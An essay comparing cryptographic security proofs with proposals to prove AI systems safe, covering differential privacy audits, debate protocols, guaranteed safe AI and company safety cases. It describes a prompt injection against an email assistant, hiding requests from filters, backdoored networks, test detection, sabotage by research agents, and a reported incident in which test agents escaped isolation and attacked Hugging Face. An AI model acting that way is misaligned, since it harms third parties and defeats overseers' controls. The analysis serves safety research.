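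P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

With a small ε, every result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's data are included. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side.

An old survey technique shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes and tells each of them to toss a coin in private. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who cheated says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Hearing a yes can multiply the odds that someone cheated by at most three, whatever else the adversary knows and however much computing power it has. The researcher can still estimate how many people cheated. If 35% say yes, about 20% have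 cheated, because 25% + 20%/2 = 35%. The random answers that protect privacy also make this estimate less precise than one from truthful answers.

The guarantees also combine. If the researcher repeats the question with new tosses, the ratio for the two answers together is at most 9, and the two values of ε add up. Developers can therefore keep a running total of ε as they train a model, limiting each example's influence and adding noise at every step. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 results, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for sharing private data.

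InstaHide, which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2020, came without a proof of this kind. It was meant to let people train a model on private pictures without revealing them. It blended each picture with several others, then randomly flipped the signs of the pixel values. Its designers described this as encryption with a one-time key, and linked the difficulty of undoing the blend to a relative of the knapsack problem.

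Carlini and colleagues broke it within months. The designers had published a challenge with 5,000 blends made from 100 private pictures, and the attackers recovered recognisable copies of the originals. The flipped signs gave little protection, because an attacker can ignore them by taking absolute values, which are the same for −0.3 and 0.3. The attackers then used a neural network to identify which blends contained the same private picture, and combined those blends to recover it. As with the Merkle-Hellman system, they did not have to solve the general problem.

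Differential privacy has also failed in practice because of errors in proofs and programs. An auditor can look for these errors by training a model many times with a certain example and many times without it. If the developers claim an ε of 0.2, including the example should make any result at most 1.22 times as likely. Suppose some result appears in 30% of the runs with the example and 5% of the runs without it, which makes it 6 times as likely. If there were enough runs to rule out chance, the auditor has refuted the claim.

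In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code for backpropagation clipping, a training method that seemed to outperform the best earlier methods by a factor of 30. They found with 99.9999999% confidence that the code violated its privacy guarantee. They write that errors in differential privacy proofs and programs are "surprisingly common" and can be very hard to detect. Ilya Mironov had shown in 2012 that rounding causes such errors in a standard way of generating the noise used for differential privacy.

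An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, since a different example might have exposed a leak. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* adds that auditors who see only a program's inputs and outputs struggle with modern systems that chain many components, and proposes that they also examine the inner steps. The audit of backpropagation clipping was possible only because its designers had stated a numerical guarantee. InstaHide's designers had given no comparable figure, so the attackers had to reconstruct the pictures to show that it was insecure.

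### The price of a proof in the two fields

A proved result in machine learning can't be overturned by a cleverer attack. Cohen and colleagues' figure of 49% is still valid, apart from the rounding problem and the small sampling error, whereas attacks reduced similar figures for unproved defences to zero within a year or two. The unproved defence most like AES is adversarial training, which resisted the 2018 attacks. But the adversarially trained network still failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, while AES has no known practical weakness.

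Provable defences also have worse drawbacks in machine learning than in cryptography. A cryptographic proof may require longer keys or slower computation, but the intended receiver still gets the right message. Certifying a classifier makes it less accurate even when nobody attacks. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used in 2022 labels 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its own and 82.8% with the lowest smoothing they reported, and they could certify only 71.1% at radius 0.5.

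The two fields also differ in how they limit the adversary. Definitions of secure encryption let the adversary request the decryption of almost any ciphertext, which is more than most real attackers can do, though these definitions still missed some real attacks. A robustness certificate allows the adversary unlimited computing power but only changes that keep an image within a small distance of the original, a limit real attackers have no reason to accept. Researchers adopted this limit because nobody has a formula for all the changes that leave a cat looking like a cat. Differential privacy probably caught on because its designers could, by contrast, state precisely what it means for one person's data to have little effect on a result.

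## Proposals to prove AI systems safe (2013 to 2026)

An AI system that writes software or gives advice can do harm in many ways besides revealing personal data, and nobody has a definition that covers them all. Anyone who wants to prove such a system safe therefore has to decide first what to prove.

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studied how to make future AI systems "friendly" to people, published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The article begins with Rabin's encryption system, cites Koblitz and Menezes, and gives three reasons for caution. Hardness assumptions are unproved, formal definitions can omit things that attackers do, and proofs can contain mistakes. One of its examples is a signature scheme that Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007. The scheme's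 four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, and other cryptographers easily broke the scheme two years later.

MIRI expected friendliness to be harder to define than security, because defining it involves a good deal of philosophy. It still wanted proofs, and the post quotes a 2005 message by MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that helps explain why. Yudkowsky was considering an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself. If each of 10,000 rewrites independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be less than 0.005%. By contrast, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the axioms are consistent.

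The post concludes that a proved system might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Cryptography's history supports the first claim, but AES is a reason to doubt the second, because it has no security reduction and yet no known practical weakness.

### Security games for AI

The most direct way to borrow from cryptography is to write down a game, as Goldwasser and Micali did for encryption. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) did this for chatbots, classifiers and agents (AI programs that take actions for a user) in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They describe all three using one procedure that learns a model from data and another that uses the model to answer a prompt.

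They then define two games. The completeness game has no adversary, and the system has to behave as intended. In the security game, the adversary has a chosen set of powers, such as seeing the model's internal numbers, adding examples to its training data or inserting text into its prompts. The adversary wins by making the system produce a result that violates a condition φ, which stands for everything the designers count as helpful and harmless.

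Suppose an assistant reads a company's email and books meetings. The condition φ might require it to book the meeting the user asked for and never to forward messages to outsiders. An attacker outside the company who hides instructions in an email can insert text into the assistant's prompt, and wins if the assistant forwards a message to an outsider.

Villa and colleagues proved that the usual approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. A useful system has to answer from what it has learned, so its answers reveal something about the data. They recommend leaving private data out of training, or letting only authorised people use a model trained on it. They also proved that designers can split φ into parts, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and reason about each part separately.

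The framework does not specify φ. Villa and colleagues write that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such general systems, and that developers, users and regulators may disagree about what is correct or useful. A model that says elephants can fly would meet the definition if that were what its developer wanted. The games are therefore most useful where someone can state φ exactly, as with the rule about forwarding email.

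Cryptographers have had more success proving that some protections fail. Vaikuntanathan's slides for the talk *Cryptography and AI* describe a 2025 result on filters, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. If the filters have less computing power than the model, a user can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filters don't. Vaikuntanathan adds that such results are all attacks and that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

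### Compact proofs

For a narrow enough task, it is easy to say what to prove. Suppose a network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. Its accuracy is the share of the 16.8 million possible inputs that it gets right. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this method to work.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs. They wrote programs that examine a network's internal numbers and calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Such a program can skip most inputs if its author understands how the network works. For example, if the network picks out the largest number and copies it, the program might compare numbers two at a time, which takes only 4,096 comparisons. The program must then use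 the worst case for everything it skipped.

A mistaken explanation of the network cannot make the result false, but it forces the program to allow for more errors, which makes the figure lower and less useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations of how networks work. A good explanation gives a short proof and a high figure.

Like certified classifiers, these proofs need no hardness assumption. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, but they tested this only on single-layer networks trained on a toy task. The main obstacle was that small errors add up. If ten parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.1, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1, in case all the errors are in the same direction. Errors with no pattern would mostly cancel, and a typical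 total would be at most about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, has tried to make such reasoning formal. Its heuristic arguments treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals occur together, and the first occurs on 1% of inputs and the second on 2%. The first estimate is that both occur on 0.02% of inputs. If someone then finds that the second signal occurs half the time the first does, the estimate rises to 0.5%.

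Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument is meant to change with the evidence. It also gives a number and the reasons for it, which a record of failed attacks does not. It is therefore a deliberate compromise between the two kinds of evidence that cryptographers use.

However, an opponent could exploit the starting assumption. Someone who trains a network with a hidden flaw can choose two signals that look unrelated but always occur together when a secret trigger is present. The estimate would then be far too low until an analyst found the connection. Cryptanalysts broke ciphers in a similar way, by finding relations that the designers had not expected.

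### Debate with a human judge

Christiano also proposed a method called debate in 2018, with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue about an answer too complicated for a person to check, and a human judge decides a small question at the end. Developers then train both systems to win.

The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The most famous theorems about such proofs apply only to exactly defined computations, and they fail if the computation queries a black box, such as a person's opinion. Adding a second prover who looks for mistakes avoids this problem.

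*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves several theorems about debaters with realistic computing power. In the simplest case, debater A drafts a long contract and writes out every step of an argument that the contract is correct. Debater B points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If every step can be judged right or wrong, the honest debater always wins, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

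Real judges disagree, so the main theorem lets A predict how they will vote. Suppose A leaves a study out of a review and says that three quarters of experts would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge polls experts and compares the result with A's figure. The size of the poll depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the experts' opinions. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million opinions. This number counts as constant in the theorem because it does not grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version in Lean with other constants, and they tell readers to trust those over the printed ones.

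A more basic limitation is that A must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Earlier forms of debate avoided this requirement by having A break a claim into smaller claims and follow only one of them at each stage, but Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit that approach.

Suppose A says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but B would have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument.

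### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw.

1. A, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and B, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A says whether B's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
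3. B gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A gains if these bear out what A said about B's earlier probability, and loses if they don't.
4. A picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. In the last round a human judges a claim small enough to check, and the verdict takes the place of B's new probabilities.

In the example, B can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. If A picks a true claim and says that 90% was too low, A gains 0.1. If A picks the false one, A loses 0.9. Since A can't tell which claim is false, A picks it one time in ten and gains nothing on average.

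An honest A needs arguments that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × e. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 8/2 = 4. In a mathematical proof of twelve steps, one wrong step is enough to break the proof, so ρ is 12. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in every round so that an honest A who loses early can recover the loss when B or the human judge later tells the truth.

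When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the result of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to other researchers, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. The protocol resists false arguments partly by giving up on true ones that look the same to the estimator, whereas Barnes's original problem was to tell the two apart.

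### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving works, has sketched how a company might use such a theorem. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the company has an AI agent that is slightly better than people at research but might sabotage its work by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims.

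| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement | A way to rule out that the agent is avoiding good strategies on purpose |
| An agent that plays this well gives mostly correct answers | The debate theorem | Evidence that arguments are stable and that human judges make few systematic errors |
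| It stays mostly correct in use | The company keeps training it on its new work | An answer for settings where one mistake could be a disaster |
| A few mistakes can't cause serious harm | Isolation, resets and checks on each paper | Assurance that copies of the agent can't coordinate across resets |

For the first gap, Buhl and colleagues list several early ideas, including the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a product's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers tend to write one to justify a finished system.

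### The debate theorem in five parts

The five-part list that Koblitz and Menezes applied to cryptography works for the 2025 debate theorem too.

The description of the system is precise but narrow. It covers yes-or-no questions, fixed rules and payoffs, and a source of randomness that both players trust. In the last round, A has to answer without seeing the rest of the debate, so that it can't tailor its evidence to that debate. The description leaves out the training process that produces A and B, and it has no rule against using one word in two senses. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define a term differently in different branches, and that a judge who sees only one branch would not notice.

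The adversary is a dishonest A that may use any strategy from a given set. It is strong in one respect, because it may break an easy question into questions that neither player can answer, and B has to cope with them. But B may consult A's strategy at every step of its calculations. In practice, B must therefore know roughly what A knows, so the theorem does not protect against an A that is much more capable than B. It also does not cover anything A does outside the debate, such as tampering with the computers that run it.

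Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them honest. They show that one prover is enough if the final answer would stay the same despite a small share of wrong human judgments. Suppose up to 5% of the judgments can be wrong without changing the answer. To change it, a prover has to falsify more than 5%, and a person who checks 60 at random will find a false one at least 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to check that the prover asked the right questions. The method can't work for every computation, because in some a single wrong judgment changes the result.

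The debate theorem makes generous assumptions about people. It treats human judgment as a function that answers each small question, and uses that function to define the right answer to the large question. If people are biased about the small questions, the theorem still holds, but the answer it defines as right is wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their safety case. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Their plan also replaces most human judging with a model that imitates people, which could introduce more errors.

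The theorem also assumes that when A argues honestly, it knows whether each of its claims is true, and that the arguments are stable. With ρ = 4 and a debate of three rounds before the final one, a guarantee of 95% correct answers allows each condition to fail on at most one question in 25,600. Training must come equally close to the equilibrium, where B plays its best reply to A and A chooses its strategy knowing this. None of these assumptions has been tested as the hardness of factoring has, by thousands of people over decades.

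Nobody has proved that ordinary training reaches this equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to debate questions about long passages of text, with commercial models as judges. After 100 rounds of training, the estimator was right only about 60% of the time and the prover had hardly changed. Two larger models did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In one sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the question.

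Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory and how models learn, but their experiment can't establish that. The models were small, the debates were short, and the researchers trained the estimator on the judges' verdicts instead of the protocol's payoffs. The result does show that setting up the right game is not enough to make models learn to play it.

The proof takes up several pages of an appendix, where other researchers can check each step. In the acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank the proof assistant Lean for rejecting Irving's "incomplete understandings" of earlier versions of the proof.

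The proof shows that a suitable B exists by describing a procedure that gradually improves B's probabilities. But each step requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that nobody can actually run the procedure. So even if the proof is correct, a developer has to hope that training will find a good B in some other way. Bellare's theorem about NMAC had a similar problem, because it relied on messages that exist but that nobody can find.

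The other difficulty resembles a tightness gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe B's effort as comparable to A's, but the theorem allows B a calculation of about

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

steps, each of which may consult A. Here q is the number of smaller claims per round, n the length of the question in bits, d the number of rounds before the last, and η the margin of error in A's payoff. With q = 12, n = 1,000, d = 3 and the margin of 1 in 25,600 from above, this comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ steps. The whole argument has only 12³ = 1,728 claims at the lowest level, so people could check all of them with far less work. Splitting each claim in two over ten rounds brings the figure down only to about 5 × 10¹⁷. A trained B might need much less, as attackers on full-domain hash seem to need more than the first proof guaranteed, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

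If the assumptions hold and training has worked, a user may conclude that A correctly answers most questions of the kind it trained on, but not that any particular answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from A's average payoff. This is reliable only if B plays well, because a dishonest A can also score highly against a B that is weak or holding back. Buhl and colleagues propose testing for this by freezing A and continuing to train B. If A's payoff then falls, B had not been playing as well as it could.

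The theorem therefore gives a company a reason to prefer this form of debate to older ones. It rules out one known way for a dishonest debater to win, much as a loose reduction rules out some simple attacks. It can't yet support a numerical claim about the error rate of a real system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Debate is meant to make an AI system's answers correct, while *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving claims about the effects of the system's actions on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate can be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

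They argue that testing can't give this kind of assurance. Testers may miss a serious fault, and an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. Conditions also change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (The upper bound at 95% confidence is about three in a million.) But other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars, and the old figure would then no longer apply.

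A warehouse robot shows how a guarantee would work. Suppose the specification is that the robot never hits anyone while it is moving. It travels at 1 metre per second at most, needs half a second to stop, and brakes whenever a person comes within 2 metres. In the world model, people move at no more than 2 metres per second. In half a second the person covers at most 1 metre and the robot at most half a metre, so at least half a metre is left when it stops. The proof is easy, but the guarantee fails if a person runs at 5 metres per second. The designers can allow for runners by making the robot brake at 3.5 metres, but it will then stop much more often.

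| Part of the claim | In guaranteed safe AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | The AI system, its hardware and the world model | The model should include every future effect that matters for safety |
| Security definition | The safety specification | Nobody has a general formal definition of harm |
| Assumption | The real world stays within what the model allows | People and new technology can behave in ways nobody modelled |
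| Proof | The verifier's certificate | Large AI systems may be too complicated to analyse |
| Interpretation | Harm is impossible, or unlikely, if the model is right | Users may forget the condition |

The most obvious objection is to the world model. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive such guarantees, and that even with a complete set, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the state of the world to apply it.

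The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues partly answers this. A guarantee holds only relative to the model, and the verifier may use many models at once when it is uncertain which is right. Where details are unknown, the model can also exaggerate the dangers, for example by assuming that everyone in the warehouse might run. This is a good answer for machines with a limited task, because a crude model can still be safe. It is less convincing for a system that can affect people in many ways, since a model that allows for everything those people might do would rule out almost any action.

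The 2024 paper sets out a research programme rather than a finished system. The nearest large example is probably the proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries in 2026. Their world model describes a processor and an operating system, and their specification is that the program exits normally. Processors are unusually easy to model because engineers designed them to follow exact rules. A chatbot affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, so a world model for it would have to predict what those people do next.

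## Arguments over requiring proofs of alignment methods

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will do what its developers intend. A rule requiring such a proof before release would therefore keep the most capable models off the market, at least for now. Whether that would be justified depends partly on how closely an AI model resembles a cipher under attack.

### The case for demanding proofs

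Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. The expert imagines a program that reads one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. A random input has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of triggering the fault, so ordinary use would never reveal it, even at a billion inputs per second, but an attacker who understands the program may still find an input that triggers it.

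The expert adds, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." An attacker is one example of an optimizer that selects for unusual outcomes. A capable AI system looking for ways to reach a goal would be another, and it might find harmful ones that its designers never considered. Testers who try a million ordinary situations learn little about the situations such a system would seek out. A proof that the system has no way to misbehave would cover them all, however clever the attacker.

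Yudkowsky asks for a written account of why the system is safe, which is broader than a theorem and should rest on as few assumptions as possible. In his example, a nervous programmer hides the password file, while an expert stores only a hash of each password, so that the system stays safe even if someone reads the file. The expert then suggests writing down the remaining assumptions as plain facts, such as that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Together these limit the chance of guessing a given password to about 1 in 1,100. The second assumption can rest on simpler ones. If the system allows one guess per second on each connection, and the attacker keeps fewer than 300,000 connections open for less than a month, the total stays below 800 billion guesses.

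Yudkowsky's attempt at an AI version is much vaguer. He assumes that training on a certain objective can produce only networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. He admits that this still needs to be broken down into neutral facts. Nobody knows which properties of a network to name, so they can't be checked the way a programmer can count the bits in a password.

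Some people with a background in cryptography reach a similar view from the record of failed defences. *A perspective on AI safety*, a short essay, observes that defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) can look convincing until someone designs an attack for them. Most of the image-classifier defences described earlier failed in this way. The essay proposes that researchers imitate hardness assumptions by stating a regularity they have observed in large models as an explicit assumption and proving that a defence works if the assumption holds. Testers would then attack the assumption. If the defence failed, everyone could tell whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault. The plan is sensible, but these assumptions would be far less tested than the hardness of factoring, which mathematicians have worked on for centuries, and a regularity in current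 models may not hold in later ones.

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, helps explain why someone might want a legal requirement instead of relying on developers' good sense. The expert estimates that making a novel system robust adds at least 50% or two years to the time it takes to build, whichever is less. Anyone with a fast, careful method can go even faster by being less careful. Developers in a race therefore have a reason to skip the proof unless their competitors must provide one too.

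### The objection that training has no opponent

In 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, rejected the comparison with computer security. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope argued that the training process won't adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI system acceptable values 99% of the time. A finished model does have adversaries, but they are the users who try to trick it, not the model itself.

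Pope also thought that perfect resistance to trickery was too strict a standard. Enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. It matters more whether a person or a model tries to avoid such situations.

If Pope is right, a high measured success rate might be enough for the training stage. How high it needs to be depends on how many models people train and how bad a failure is. With a 99% success rate and independent failures, the chance that at least one of 100 models goes wrong is 63%. That may be tolerable if a failure means a rude chatbot, but not if it means damage nobody can undo.

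Yudkowsky's point about optimization also applies to training, even without an opponent. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the people scoring a model's answers tend to prefer confident mistakes to honest doubt, training will teach the model to make confident mistakes, even though nobody planned it. Pope advised against rewarding bad behaviour but conceded that avoiding it isn't easy, because developers often use another trained network to assign rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards.

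Paul Christiano gives another reason to keep the comparison. In a passage quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he writes that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem". If a serious failure could arise by itself, an attacker will probably provoke it first. A developer who defends only against accidents would therefore overlook the likely first cause of the failure.

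Pope accepted that a badly misaligned AI would itself become an opponent, but thought developers could avoid creating one. An incident in July 2026 bears on this. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

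These agents worked against their developers' controls without any outside attacker directing them, which weakens Pope's claim that the hostile search comes from users. Their behavior doesn't refute the claim about training, because they were taking part in a hacking test and seem to have been looking for information about their scores, so they need not have had any lasting hostile aim. Still, anyone designing the isolation for such agents should plan for an adversary.

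### Proofs and the real world

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, question how much a proof could establish even if someone had one. A mathematical conclusion follows with certainty from its axioms, but a claim about the world depends on observation and can always turn out to be wrong. "This program will not leak your password" is a claim about the world, so anyone who supports it with a theorem must also show by observation that the theorem's mathematical model fits the program. Newton's formula for falling bodies, for example, leaves out air resistance, and people had to drop things to learn that it works for a brick but not for a feather.

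For someone deciding whether to release a system, then, proof and testing differ in degree. If there is a 10% chance that the model behind a proof leaves out something important, and half of such omissions are dangerous, the release carries a 5% risk even if the proof is perfect. Checking the proof by machine might remove a further 0.1% risk from errors in the proof itself, which hardly changes the total. Bluetooth pairing and WPA2 both failed because the models behind their proofs left something out.

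A defender of proofs can answer that testers must also assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Testers face a larger doubt as well, because they must assume that the cases they didn't try resemble the ones they did. The program with 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs shows how badly that second assumption can fail. A proof leaves doubt only about its assumptions, which people can examine one by one.

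Herley and van Oorschot also offer a useful standard for both kinds of evidence, the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Having to name that observation forces people to make vague claims precise. The 2011 theorem about TLS met this standard because it came with a timing condition that researchers could test on real programs. A company that calls its model "safe" without saying what observation would show otherwise does not meet it.

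### Definitions before theorems

Bellare thought that writing the definition was the most important step in a security proof, and Vaikuntanathan has remarked that alignment still has no definition. If both are right, a general requirement for proofs is premature, because a developer could satisfy it by proving something trivial. For example, the developer might prove that its chatbot never prints any word on a list of poisons. Even if the theorem were true and machine-checked, the chatbot could still explain how to make a poison without naming it.

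Waiting for a perfect definition would be a mistake too, because cryptographers improved their definitions by trying to use them. For example, they replaced Rabin's weaker goal with semantic security, which they later strengthened. Each definition could expose some bad systems before a stricter one replaced it.

A regulator could also limit the requirement to rules that people can already state exactly, such as the rule that the program isolating a model must never let it open a network connection. Proofs that such rules hold would leave much of the model's behaviour uncovered, but they would make it harder for the model to act on a bad intention.

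### How an AI model differs from a cipher

The designers of AES chose every step of the cipher, partly so they could prove limits on the attacks they knew. AI developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody picked individually, which makes proofs about the result harder. Pope noted that networks also tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptographic system. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss, or combine the changes from separate training on two tasks to get a model that does both.

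This difference is real, but a system that tolerates accidental changes may still be vulnerable to chosen ones. An image classifier will usually tolerate random noise but fail when an attacker calculates a change of the same size. The difference also matters less for the ordinary software around a model. People write the code that isolates a model or limits its permissions, so they can design it with a proof in mind, as the builders of the operating-system core seL4 did.

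Most cryptographers accept a definition of secrecy, but people disagree about what they want from AI. Pope answers that training needs examples more than a definition. Developers have huge numbers of texts in which people act helpfully and decently, so ordinary human values may be easier to teach than to write down. Parents raise decent children without a formal specification. If this works, it would help alignment but not proofs, because a theorem still needs a precise statement of what the model has learned.

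Longer keys give cryptographers a margin of safety for little extra computation. AI developers have no comparable setting to increase, so they add more layers of defence. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But in MIRI's dialogue, the expert mocks a programmer who hides seven keys in seven places, since a thief who can read the disk directly gets them all. Monitors trained on similar data may share weaknesses in the same way. If 8% of harmful actions get past every such monitor for the same reason, ten monitors together still miss at least 8%. The closest thing AI has to a safety margin is that models can't yet do the worst things people fear, and this margin shrinks as models improve.

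Cryptographers around the world have attacked AES in public since 1998. But leading AI models are mostly closed, and companies replace them within months. Outsiders can prompt these models, but few can examine their internals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

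Rapid replacement is also a problem for proofs, since a theorem about one network's weights doesn't cover the network that replaces it. Training methods stay in use longer. Researchers have published attacks on adversarial training for years, across many networks, and they could build up similar records for alignment methods. They would also have to show that a method that worked on one generation of models works on the next, more capable one.

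A cipher encrypts the same way no matter who is studying it, but an AI model may detect a test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. The model's testers are then more like the least effective reviewers in the earlier calculation, whose failure to find a weakness barely lowered the risk. Of the differences between ciphers and AI models, this one most favours proofs, because a theorem about what a network computes is true whether or not the network detects a test.

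### The evidence companies offer now

AI companies currently base their arguments that their models are safe on tests, monitoring and physical or software barriers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

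By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. It isolates models during research, tests and monitors those its staff use, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

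Anthropic's risk report claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. METR examined this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

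Every conditional security proof assumes a limit on the adversary's computing power, and METR's argument from limited capability similarly depends on what the models can do. But a cryptographer can choose a 128-bit key and expect it to remain secure for decades as computers get faster, whereas a company's next model may exceed the capability limit within months. The argument therefore needs a date, which Anthropic gave, and it has to be made again for each new model.

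A cryptographer would also welcome a review by people who did not build the system and are free to disagree in public. Such a review is worth having because outsiders broke many image-classifier defences that had survived their designers' own attacks.

The secrecy would be harder to accept. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a company could hide the equivalent of a key, such as a password or the exact questions in a future test, but its case for safety could not depend on hiding how the monitoring works or how often it fails.

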